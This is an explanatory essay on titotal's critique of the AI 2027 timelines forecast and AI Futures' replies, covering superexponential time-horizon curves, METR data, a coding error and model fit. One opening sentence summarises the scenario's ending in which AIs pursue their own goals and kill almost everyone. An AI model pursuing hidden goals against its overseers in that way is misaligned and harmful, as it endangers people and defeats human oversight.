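# titotal's rejoinder to AI Futures over the AI 2027 timelines model

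## The AI 2027 timelines model and the exchange over it

AI 2027, released in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project (AI Futures), is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and 2030. In the story, AI systems are doing all the coding at a leading American company by early 2027. Their work speeds up AI research, and within about a year the company has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China although its AIs show signs of pursuing their own goals, and in 2030 those AIs kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and moves to a safer design, and humanity survives. AI Futures counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks.

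One of the story's five research supplements, the timelines forecast, set out a quantitative model of when AI would automate coding. In June, a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), which concluded that the model had neither a strong conceptual justification nor validation against existing data. AI Futures defended the model twice, titotal answered briefly, and AI Futures replaced the model at the end of the year.

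The AI 2027 story was first drafted before the timelines forecast and did not come from it. Eli Lifland, the AI Futures forecaster who did much of the work on the model, gave this account in episode 50 of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI risk research (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He wrote the first draft in early 2024, and its overall timeline matched what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then considered the median outcome. The forecast came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and it served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning. A flaw in the model therefore weakens the published case for 2027 but does not by itself show that Kokotajlo's earlier judgment was wrong.

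### Superhuman coders and time horizons

The model forecasts when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder (SC). AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, repeats the original definition of an SC as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, while being much faster and cheaper. titotal takes "much" to mean thirty times faster and thirty times cheaper, and describes the SC as doing the job of an AI researcher. That description is too broad, because the definition covers only coding and the scenario leaves further time for AI to master the rest of research.

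The model measures how far present systems are from an SC by their time horizons, a metric from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AIs a set of software and research tasks and times skilled people on the same kinds of task. A task's length is the time these people need to complete it. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it completes 80% of the tasks that take a skilled programmer one hour, and does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. The time the AI itself takes doesn't affect its horizon. The AI 2027 model uses 80% horizons throughout.

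METR's report found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and roughly every four months from 2024 onward. The trend was based on eleven AI models. titotal points out that the people METR timed were not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand, so a comparison with experts on familiar tasks would give shorter horizons. More important for a forecast, METR's tasks at the time of the exchange took people 30 hours at most. A horizon of several months or years was far beyond anything METR had measured, and forecasters had to decide for themselves what it would mean. AI Futures later specified two conditions that METR does not impose: the AI must finish as quickly as a typical programmer who does such work at the company, and it must use no more than a proportionate share of computing power.

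### The two methods

The first method, time-horizon-extension, extends METR's trend until it reaches a horizon that the forecaster thinks is sufficient for an SC. It starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The median estimate for the first doubling is 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland set the required horizon at 10 years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at 1.5 months.

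These two thresholds differ by a factor of eighty, but at a constant 4.5 months per doubling they are only about two years apart. With a working year of 2,000 hours, going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months takes ten doublings, and going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes a little over sixteen. That puts Jurkovic's threshold just under four years away and Lifland's about six.

The pace of the doublings need not stay constant, however. The forecasters split their probability among three shapes of growth:

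- exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time (45%);
- superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, by 10% in this model (45%);
- subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes longer (10%).

Those weights go with Lifland's parameters. The sixteen doublings to a 10-year horizon take about three years on the superexponential curve instead of six, which is why so much of the later argument concerns the choice of curve.

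All these durations are in months of progress at roughly the 2024 pace, and the model makes two adjustments to turn them into a date. It adds a few months for the SC to become cheap and fast enough, then accounts for how much AI speeds up AI research, which AI Futures calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. The multiplier starts at about 1.1 and, on Lifland's median estimate, reaches 8.5 when the SC arrives, though a coding error made it climb too early. Because better algorithms do not produce more chips, the model averages the multiplier with a constant 1 for computing power, so overall progress at the SC stage runs at 4.75 times the original pace. As a result, even the "exponential" case bends upward when plotted against calendar time. AI Futures accepted that readers could misunderstand the label and added a qualifier to the write-up.

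Since nobody knows the true values, the program draws most inputs at random from a distribution around each forecaster's best guess, computes a date, and repeats this many times. The starting horizon stays at 15 minutes in every run. With Lifland's parameters, half the runs reach an SC by August 2027, and about 55% by the end of that year.

AI Futures preferred the second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts by estimating when AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine-learning research engineering tasks. The forecasters took that score to be the level of the best human. (Whether RE-Bench plays any real part in the method became part of the dispute.) From that date the model extends time horizons much as the first method does, but it stops at a lower threshold, when AI can handle well-specified software projects, with tests supplied, that take a person about half a month.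 Actual work at an AI company is messier, so the model adds a series of "gaps", each a direct estimate of the time needed for one more step, such as coping with much larger bodies of code. Using the central estimates, titotal counts about 18 months for the horizon stage and 24.5 months for the rest, before allowing for AI speeding up the research. As in the first method, that speed-up has a large effect. With Lifland's parameters, the median is December 2028, and removing the speed-up makes it four years later.

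Neither date was the authors' overall forecast. At publication, Lifland's own median for the SC was 2030, because he thought factors outside the model were more likely to delay the SC than hasten it, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. The headline figure of the timelines forecast also showed a median of 2032 from a third set of estimates, by the forecasting company FutureSearch. The year in the title was the authors' most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work. The median in such a forecast can easily be later than the most likely year, because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a little before it, which gives the distribution a long tail of later dates. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's drafts to make them more engaging, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe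 2028, it's complicated". titotal acknowledged the distinction at the outset, and the dispute is over whether the model gives good reason to regard 2027 as plausible.

### The exchange

titotal's known rejoinder to AI Futures consists of two forum comments, one of about five hundred words from June 2025 and one of about a hundred from January 2026. Neither goes through the defence point by point. Most of what titotal has to say against the model is in the original critique, which came before any defence existed, and the longer of the two comments came six months before AI Futures set out its fullest case.

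The model had been public for two months when the critique appeared. AI Futures had offered a bounty to people who found mistakes in its work, and Lifland had already revised the model. The revision went up on the website on 8 June without an announcement. It gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the two methods, and still gave a 25–40% chance of an SC by the end of 2027.

titotal published the critique on 19 June, on Substack, the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement) and the related site LessWrong. It is almost as long as the write-up it examines and deals with the timelines forecast alone. titotal wrote most of it before the June revision and added a few first thoughts on that version, holding back a proper verdict until Lifland had documented it. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors. The complaint goes beyond the choice of numbers: titotal held that the structure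 of the model was itself doubtful, that hardly anyone had tested it against data, and that the write-up in places misdescribed the code. On titotal's account a reader who saw the graphs and the simulations would credit the forecast with a rigour it did not have, and some people were making life decisions on the strength of it.

Lifland replied the same day in a comment that also spoke for Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 and accepted several corrections. They agreed that a graph members of the team had circulated did not closely represent the model's typical trajectory, and they dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They maintained that a superhuman coder (SC) by 2027 was a serious possibility and that theirs was still the least bad timelines model available, so critics who wanted a better one should build it. Lifland first wrote that the criticisms would not shift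 the group's overall median by much, but he later edited the comment to say they might.

titotal answered this one in the longer of two comments, posted on LessWrong and also on the Substack blog, in reply to Kokotajlo. titotal thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for engaging in good faith and rewarding criticism, but put off most of the points until Lifland had written up the revised model in depth. The exception was superexponential growth, on which Lifland had offered further argument. titotal raised a new objection to it, warning that it was more tentative than the critique. At very long horizons, titotal argued, the curve requires enormous gains within weeks, and it is hard to see what would cause them. The June reply withdrew nothing from the critique, but it did not answer Lifland's case for intuitive estimates or for publishing an imperfect model.

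The write-up that titotal was waiting for came as part of a long defence that AI Futures published in December 2025. The defence takes the critique's objections one at a time and, like the critique, concentrates on the first method. AI Futures rejects most of the objections but concedes the coding error, which had put the median about nine months too early, and agrees that the reasoning behind superexponential growth was underdeveloped in April. The post replaces that reasoning with a much fuller argument and adds new checks of the corrected model against past data. titotal's June comment came before this new material and so could not have addressed it.

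On 31 December, AI Futures released a new model that forecasts when coding will be fully automated, a milestone it calls the automated coder, instead of when the superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. The same day, Vasco Grilo, a regular commenter on the EA Forum, asked titotal there for an opinion on the new model.

In a comment on 20 January 2026, titotal replied that they were "not super excited about revisiting the model" but would probably look at it at some point. After a quick look, titotal had found no attempt to validate it against actual data and wanted to see one. titotal added that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year after publication while AI 2027's prediction of superexponential growth had not, so AI Futures would need a strong case for anyone to trust the replacement. titotal did not mention the December defence.

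## Arguments over whether time-horizon growth must speed up

The April write-up described superexponential growth only in words, as doublings that each take 10% less time than the last. For the critique, titotal worked out the equation. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the length of the first doubling and α the reduction, here 0.1. The doublings then take T₀, T₀(1 − α), T₀(1 − α)² and so on. This is a geometric series, so the time needed for n doublings is

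t = T₀ (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t, which is ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α). Each doubling multiplies the horizon by two, so

H(t) = H₀ (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the median inputs, this becomes 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), where t is in months. The exponent is negative, so the horizon grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero, which happens at T₀/α, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months because the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Past that point the formula has no meaning, and titotal got a complex number when entering the year 2030.

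The table shows how far this curve departs from an exponential with the same first doubling. It assumes a 2,000-hour working year and leaves out any speed-up from AI-assisted research.

| 80% time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-year | 13.0 | 58 months | 33.5 months |
| 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 months | 36.9 months |
| 1,000 work-years | 22.9 | 103 months | 41.0 months |
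| 10,000 work-years | 26.3 | 118 months | 42.2 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

The expression T₀/α contains neither the starting horizon nor the threshold for a superhuman coder (SC). titotal found this absurd because, on this curve, an AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would still reach a threshold of a trillion years within 45 months. A Reddit user had tried something similar with the full simulation, lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

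The AI Futures Project accepted the algebra but rejected the experiment. It argued that if growth is superexponential, the doubling time depends on how capable AIs already are, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. The whole curve then shifts to the right, and horizons still double at today's pace when they reach 15 minutes. In AI Futures' illustration, the present doubling time is five months and the starting horizon drops to one millisecond, nearly twenty doublings lower. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first doubling from there would take about 40 months, and the climb back to 15 minutes would take about 29 years.

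That answers the nanosecond example well. It also shows that the date of the infinity depends entirely on T₀ and α. Across the forecasters' 80% interval for the first doubling, the infinity falls between 25 and 90 months away. They gave no interval for α, although cutting it to 5% would double the wait. Lifland said on AXRP that the original value was a crude choice that had seemed roughly reasonable.

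### titotal's five-week objection

In the June reply, titotal considered the far end of the curve. The time horizon takes about 23 doublings to grow from 15 minutes to 1,000 work-years, and by then each doubling takes only 12 days. Reaching 10,000 work-years takes another 3.3 doublings, or about five weeks on the median curve.

titotal asked what this would mean for two successive models. The first completes 80% of tasks that take 1,000 work-years, but perhaps 40% of tasks ten times as long. Five weeks later, a new model completes 80% of the longer tasks too. titotal based the 40% on the present ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, roughly four to one. If the odds of success keep falling at that rate, the figure is closer to 29%, so the jump is even larger than titotal thought.

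Progress since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has come from far more computing power and training data, new techniques and a growing workforce. titotal argued that none of these changes much in five weeks, and that algorithmic breakthroughs do not arrive on a regular schedule. Help from AI researchers cannot explain such rapid growth, titotal added, because the model accounts for that help elsewhere. There is also no time to finish the longest tasks, since an AI working thirty times faster than a human would need 33 years for a single 1,000-year task. titotal asked whether the curve assumed an algorithm so perfect that AI would no longer need retraining.

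titotal suspected that the idea came from intuitions about people. Someone who does one-year tasks well can probably be trusted with a ten-year task. But a person facing a 100-year task, in the sense of a year's work for a team of a hundred, might first spend years on another degree, read the literature and learn from an expert, and would go on learning during the work. For an AI, the equivalent would be new algorithms, data, computing power and training. That amounts to building a new model, which takes much longer than a few weeks.

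Finally, titotal suspected double counting. The model already includes AI speeding up AI research, and titotal thought the superexponential curve might include some of the same gain.

### The argument from infinite horizons

AI Futures' December defence starts from a passage in METR's report, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) observed there that if an AI can do every task human experts can do with a success rate of at least X%, its X% horizon is infinite by definition, because its success rate doesn't fall below X% at any task length. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, horizon growth must at some point have been faster than any exponential.

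In April, AI Futures had been unwilling to rely on this argument. It noted that METR grades AIs on their absolute success rate, and that the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps declining with task length. In his critique, titotal emphasized that hesitation and added that an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean a task that would take a human infinite time. The objection about infinite time misreads the claim, which concerns tasks of every finite length.

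By December, AI Futures thought a superintelligence would likely have an infinite time horizon, and traced much of the disagreement to two meanings of "time horizon". In the human-relative sense, which METR and AI Futures use, a task's length is the time it takes people who succeed at it. In the intrinsic sense, length stands for the task's difficulty, such as the number of steps or subtasks. An infinite horizon sounds impossible in the intrinsic sense, because some tasks will be too difficult for any AI, but in the human-relative sense it only requires the AI to do whatever humans can do. AI Futures saw the appeal of the intrinsic sense but had not found a way to make it precise.

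Under AI Futures' speed condition, an AI can spend up to 1,000 years on a 1,000-year task, so titotal's 33 years would count as a success. But nobody could run such a test, so horizons this long can only be extrapolated.

To see whether success might stay above 80% at every length, Lifland imagined human coders sped up a hundredfold. If their performance had no randomness, they would finish every task that ordinary coders finish, only sooner, and their horizon would be infinite. With randomness, some attempts fail. Suppose an ordinary coder succeeds with probability p. The fast coder has time for 100 attempts, and if these are independent and the coder can recognise a success, the chance that at least one works is

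1 − (1 − p)^100

This is 87% for p = 0.02 and stays above 80% as long as p is at least 0.016. With a speed-up of a million, p could be as low as 1.6 in a million. Lifland took the exercise as further support for infinite horizons.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that p stays above some minimum however long the task, because the available data on people suggest otherwise. METR recorded how often its human testers succeeded. A forum post from early 2026, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, extends the curve fitted to those results to estimate success rates of 22% for 16-hour tasks and about 3% for one-month tasks. If the decline continued, p would drop below 0.016 at around two months, and the hundredfold coder would have a finite horizon. This is weak evidence, since METR thinks its testers had too little incentive to finish long tasks, and the curve extends far beyond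 the task lengths they attempted. Still, it shows that the conclusion depends on an assumption about human reliability.

The same post makes the point in general form. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each AI's results, with the log-odds of success equal to a − b × log(length). The 80% horizon is the length at which the log-odds equal 1.39, which corresponds to 80% success, so log(horizon) = (a − 1.39)/b. The horizon becomes infinite only if b shrinks to zero, meaning the AI completes long tasks as reliably as short ones. An AI that only matched people would still have a positive b, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. The post therefore proposes a different measure, the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than the human testers. This measure becomes infinite once the AI's log-odds fall no faster with task length than the humans' do, provided the AI is also more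 reliable on the shortest tasks.

An AI can be better than humans at every task length and still have a finite 80% horizon. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the example of a task that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour and that an AI completes 30% of the time. METR's method counts the AI as falling short of a one-hour 50% horizon, though it does far better than people. Lifland preferred to define the horizon by how long a human would take, assuming the human always finishes eventually, if necessary by trying every possible strategy. This assumption removes human failure from the definition, but it does not hold in METR's data.

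AI Futures also considered the case in which a superintelligence has an enormous but finite horizon, such as a million or a billion years. It suggested estimating the arrival of superintelligence by some other method and then checking whether an exponential would get there in time. At METR's long-run rate of seven months per doubling, an exponential goes from 15 minutes to a million work-years in about nineteen years. That is too slow for someone who expects superintelligence within a decade but fast enough for someone who expects it in 2050, so this version of the argument that growth must speed up depends on already having short timelines.

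### The argument from shared skills

The second argument concerns what an AI must learn to reach the next doubling. Lifland divides skills into specialised knowledge and long-horizon agency (planning, breaking a task into parts, sensing which directions are promising, and noticing and correcting mistakes). Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more knowledge, which comes in many unrelated pieces, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better agency. The same agency skills help with many different tasks, and repeatedly within one long task, so a modest improvement in them should extend the horizon further when it is already long.

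This intuition has a plausible mechanism, but Lifland admitted on AXRP that he had trouble stating it in a formally sound way. The critique had already raised a problem with an earlier version. Today's AIs learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. titotal thought that an amateur could get through a one-week job by following tutorials, while a one-year job needs someone with years of experience. Shared skills may make long tasks easier to learn in principle, but scarce training data could cancel that advantage. The December defence does not address this problem.

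### How far the arguments answer titotal

The defence does not mention the five-week example either, but it suggests a reply. AI Futures expects the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability, to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute rather than shoot upwards. This is equivalent to exponential growth in time horizons. On this view, AI improves steadily, and growth in the time horizon speeds up because of how METR defines it.

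titotal's jump in reliability also assumes that success will always fall off with task length as steeply as it does now. Lifland expects the decline to flatten as AIs get better at long tasks, though he said on AXRP that this did not seem to be happening yet. Suppose the 50% horizon were 1,000 times the 80% horizon instead of four times. An AI that succeeded at 80% of 1,000-year tasks would then succeed at about 72% of 10,000-year tasks, and five weeks of ordinary progress would only have to supply the remaining eight points. That is much easier to believe than a jump from 40%. The objection therefore has most force if the slope stays as it is, and future measurements can show whether it does.

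The example also lies well beyond the range the forecast usually needed, since neither forecaster's median threshold for an SC was above 10 years. Within that range the curve is less extreme but still steep, with the horizon growing from one work-year to ten in 3.4 months, compared with 15 months on the exponential. titotal's question about the cause also applies there, though less strongly.

The double-counting charge is weaker. In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and automated research changes how fast effective compute accumulates. Either effect could exist without the other, and neither of the December arguments relies on AI doing research. Double counting could still occur if AI assistance had already sped up the trend from which the forecasters took their doubling time, but AI Futures estimates that AI made research only 3–8% faster during 2024, too little to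 matter much. The illustrative graph that AI Futures circulated in the spring did combine the two effects, because it used a reduction of 15% per doubling partly as a crude stand-in for automation.

titotal was right to be suspicious of the total, however. Lifland acknowledged on AXRP that the old model gave research automation too large an effect. It assumed that doubling the productivity of research would double the rate of progress, and so ignored that improvements become harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

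AI Futures' case is weakest on timing. Even if the time horizon becomes infinite at some unknown level of effective compute, it could grow almost exponentially until shortly before that point. A superhuman coder also needs only a finite horizon, which exponential growth would eventually reach. AI Futures concedes that growth could speed up this late, but thinks a gradual speed-up is more likely. Neither argument shows that each doubling must be easier than the last by the same fraction. titotal had pointed out that countless curves grow faster than an exponential, and that some of them never become infinite.

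Lifland tested the chosen curve against his own intuitions. He estimated the relative difficulty of various increases in the horizon without knowing what his answers would imply for d, the doubling difficulty growth factor. This factor equals 1 − α and was 0.9 in the original model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing one to four weeks with one to four years gave about 0.7. Assuming 40-hour weeks, these values mean that going from one to four weeks is about two-thirds as hard as going from one to four hours, and going from one to four years is about a seventh as hard as going from one to four weeks.

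No single d fits both answers. AI Futures recognised that the original curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones. Lifland thought a substantial speed-up would begin somewhere between week-long and month-long tasks, whereas the April model applied the full 10% from the first doubling at 15 minutes. He tried other functions, found none that was both better and comparably simple, and kept the same form for the new model. He stressed that the estimates are one person's guesses, but they support titotal's complaint that AI Futures had not justified this particular curve.

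They did not make Lifland less confident that growth would be superexponential in some form. He had originally put the probability at 45% because he thought growth probably should be superexponential, but saw little empirical support and knew that many people disagreed. By December he considered 45% too low, and on AXRP in 2026 he raised it to about 90%, though he remained very uncertain about how strong the effect would be. In the LessWrong thread *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton called it unreasonable to give more than about 5% to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. His estimate is not directly comparable to Lifland's, because it concerns a fit to measurements, while Lifland's rests mainly on the conceptual arguments.

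When Filan suggested that someone with other intuitions could just as legitimately have the curve reach infinity in 2045, Lifland replied that this was unavoidable until forecasters agreed on a trend to extrapolate. The choice of curve greatly affects the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, but it isn't the only factor. In his June comment, Lifland estimated that a reader who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model would still put that chance above 10%.

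## How well the model fits past data

If a model's equations describe how AI progresses, running them backwards from 2025 should roughly reproduce the progress of earlier years. AI Futures had not tried this before publishing its forecast. titotal ran the test for the critique by giving the simulation negative time steps, and the results were the strongest evidence against the model. The June reply did not discuss it again, so all of titotal's objections in this section come from the critique.

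### The backcast and the coding error

titotal backcast the AI R&D progress multiplier and the time horizon. The multiplier should be 1 when AI gives researchers no help. The model set it at about 1.1 for early 2025, but its value for 2022 came out at about 0.6, as though AI had been slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024. To get 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 from the same equation, titotal calculated, the multiplier at the superhuman coder (SC) stage would have to be 1.17, which would remove almost all of the speed-up. titotal concluded that the equation was unjustified.

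AI Futures traced the problem to a coding error. Let m₀ be the present multiplier, m₁ the multiplier at the SC stage, and f the fraction of the progress between them that AI has made. The code used

m₀ × (m₁ / m₀)^f

but Lifland had meant to use

1 + (m₀ − 1) × ((m₁ − 1) / (m₀ − 1))^f

In the intended version the human contribution stays at 1 and only the part that AI adds grows exponentially. The difference matters in both directions, as Lifland's median values of 1.1 and 8.5 show:

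| Progress towards SC (f) | Multiplier in the code | Intended multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −50% (the past) | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| 0 (early 2025) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% (SC) | 8.50 | 8.50 |

At the halfway point, the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, instead of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. The mistake that caused the model to show AI as a hindrance in 2022 therefore also caused it to greatly overestimate AI's help in the years just ahead.

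*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) described a rate of progress that rises exponentially from its starting value to its final one. The code computed the same thing, so a reader could not have caught the error by comparing the code with the text. AI Futures Project's best evidence of Lifland's intention was that the original code stored each multiplier with 1 already subtracted. Lifland took responsibility for the error.

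The corrected formula has much the same shape as one that Zvi Mowshowitz, a defender of the model, had suggested in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025). He accepted titotal's calculation for 2022 but thought that AI might have sped up research by only 10% so far and still speed it up far more once AI agents became useful enough to work alone. To test the correction, AI Futures collected estimates of the multiplier for past AI models from six people, including Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic, before looking at the new backcast. The curve matched the estimates within their uncertainty, which removes the contradiction titotal found. This only checks consistency, because nobody has measured the multiplier and the estimates came mostly from the forecasters and their colleagues.

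Part of titotal's objection still holds after the correction. titotal had pointed out that only relative speeds matter in this model, because it measures progress in months at the 2024 pace. AI Futures agrees that a starting value of 1.1 made no sense on that scale, since AI was already helping researchers somewhat in 2024 and the gain since then must have been smaller.

titotal's exponential curve came fairly close to METR's past measurements of time horizons, while the superexponential curve missed them badly. AI Futures found the same pattern when it repeated the comparison with Lifland's inputs. But the coding error had distorted both curves. If research runs at 0.6 of its 2024 pace, a doubling that should take 4.5 months takes 7.5, which happens to be close to METR's long-run figure of seven, so the exponential curve fitted because of the error. The superexponential curve already has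 longer doublings in the past, and the error lengthened them further.

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, gives an idea of the sizes involved. METR's data put its 80% horizon at about two seconds. Counting back from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Lifland's median inputs gives roughly the following:

| Curve | GPT-3's horizon, published code | GPT-3's horizon, corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.8 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
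| Superexponential | 13 seconds | 4 seconds |

The correction improved the fit of the superexponential curve, which titotal had criticised most, and worsened the fit of the exponential. The exponential now fits METR's three earliest points less closely, though it fits those from 2024 onward better. AI Futures attributed much of the superexponential's good fit to luck, since nobody had looked at the fit before publication.

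AI Futures does not count the exponential's poor backcast as evidence against its forecast, because anyone who thinks that growth sped up in 2024 will choose a doubling time that is too short for 2019. It also gives little weight to METR's results for models before GPT-3.5, since they rest on a separate set of very short tasks, and it thinks GPT-3's horizon should be about zero. Those reasons are fair, but the early points best distinguish the two curves, so without them the superexponential's good fit is also much weaker evidence. AI Futures accepts this, and says that the past data provide little evidence for superexponential growth compared with its conceptual arguments.

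Mowshowitz saw no reason to expect the superexponential curve to match past data, because he thought it described something that would happen in the future. This would be a good answer if the model had applied the superexponential effect only from some longer horizon onward. But the April version applied it from the first doubling, and nothing in the equation distinguished 2025 from other years.

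The graph on the AI 2027 website could not settle how well the model fit past data, although its curve passed neatly through METR's results. It left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons AI Futures considered too short to be meaningful. titotal asked why two seconds was too short to be meaningful when eight seconds, GPT-3.5's horizon, was not. The curve also did not come from running the model, and AI Futures later found a separate bug in the curve's code, which made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier instead of each doubling of the horizon itself.

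### What the corrections did to the forecast

Correcting the interpolation, with nothing else changed, moved the median date for an SC in the time-horizon-extension model nine months later.

AI Futures also gives a larger figure for all the fixes and improvements prompted by titotal and by Peter Johnson, another critic, whom it paid $500, along with a few small changes of its own. These changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Most of that shift predates titotal's critique. Lifland's revision of May 2025, which he credited to Johnson's suggestions, had already moved the median 18 months, to February 2029. Thirteen of those months came from taking better account of the diminishing returns to software research, and another five from making superexponential growth more likely to begin at longer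 horizons. The nine months from February to November 2029 match the effect of the interpolation fix.

AI Futures calls revisions of this size normal in a young field. It cites Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier forecast that inspired much of its own, where better values for a few key inputs move the median from about 2040 to about 2030. The comparison is fair, but it also supports titotal's view that models of this kind are too fragile for anyone to rely on their dates. The remaining 30% is enough to keep 2027 plausible if one accepts the model's other assumptions, but removing errors does not provide evidence for those assumptions.

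### Many curves through eleven points

Even a perfect fit to past data would have been little evidence that the model's forecast was right. titotal showed this by fitting two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's eleven data points. The first was the superexponential without any AI speed-up of research. Its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes and a first doubling time of 4.6 months, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the one before. The second, which titotal named "quadexp", also grows faster than an exponential but never becomes infinite. The two curves are almost indistinguishable over the period of the data, and titotal found that both fit better than the curves AI Futures used. By 2030, the first has reached infinity, while the second has reached a horizon of a few months.

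titotal then drew six curves, each with a story to explain why some of the data deserved more weight than the rest. The fastest reaches both forecasters' thresholds for an SC in mid-2026. METR's plain exponential reaches Jurkovic's in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off, never reaches either. titotal endorsed none of them.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to newer data, METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, and found that growth had passed its steepest point in June 2025. METR had fitted the same type of curve and put that point far in the future. The newer fit had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured the error in minutes of horizon, whereas METR fitted logarithms. An error in minutes depends almost entirely on the few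 most recent models. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer one of their own. Horizons have kept growing since.

AI Futures liked titotal's six curves and said they would have suited its own blog. Both sides agree that the data are compatible with very different futures, but they disagree about how to forecast from them. titotal argues that eleven points cannot support a model with about nine parameters, let alone the five or so more in the benchmarks-and-gaps version, and that METR was right to stop at a simple exponential. AI Futures replies that a forecast should not be tied tightly to so few points, which are noisy and combine three different sets of tasks, and that the trend could change. If the model left out the automation of research, for example, the forecasters would have to allow for it by intuition, and they think including that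 guess in the model is more transparent.

This is a reasonable case for including uncertain factors. But if a forecaster doesn't let past data constrain the model much, the data can't give the forecast much support. The forecast then has to rest on the arguments for the model's structure and the judgement behind its inputs.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

AI Futures could answer criticism of the first method by saying it preferred the second. titotal thought the second was worse in many ways because it added complications without justification.

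The model begins with RE-Bench, on which the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6, compared with a median of 0.66 for human testers after eight hours. To predict when AI would reach 1.5, the forecasters fitted a logistic curve to past high scores. A logistic curve needs a ceiling, which they assumed to be 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Lifland and Jurkovic derived a lower average of 1.67 from METR's estimates of the highest achievable scores, so the assumed ceiling was somewhat high.

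titotal objected that scores so far cannot reveal the ceiling. A free fit put it barely above the current score, and any ceiling below 1.5 would mean that AI never reached the target. The write-up had said that changing the ceiling made little difference, but the forecasters had only tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, all well above the best human. AI Futures added the words "within this range" and kept the assumption. Lifland's answer to the free fit was a strong one: it implied a maximum of about 0.5, although METR's reference solutions score 1.0. The data alone could not fix the ceiling, but other knowledge ruled out the lowest values.

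The more serious complaint was that the simulation did not use this fit, which gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. Instead, it used dates the forecasters had set by judgement: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. According to the write-up, the fit probably made progress look slightly too fast, since METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. That may explain Lifland's later median, but not why both distributions peak about half a year before the fitted one.

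titotal at first went further and accused the write-up of omitting the saturation dates altogether, calling this its most clear-cut falsehood. The dates were in fact in a table in the RE-Bench section. titotal apologised and withdrew the charge of falsehood, but maintained that readers would assume the curve had supplied the dates. AI Futures agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence saying that the forecasts were only partly based on the fit. It denied that the original had implied otherwise, since two forecasters could not have got different dates from one curve. It also defended the practice of adjusting a fit by judgement, and Mowshowitz agreed with that in principle while finding Jurkovic's dates unreasonably early.

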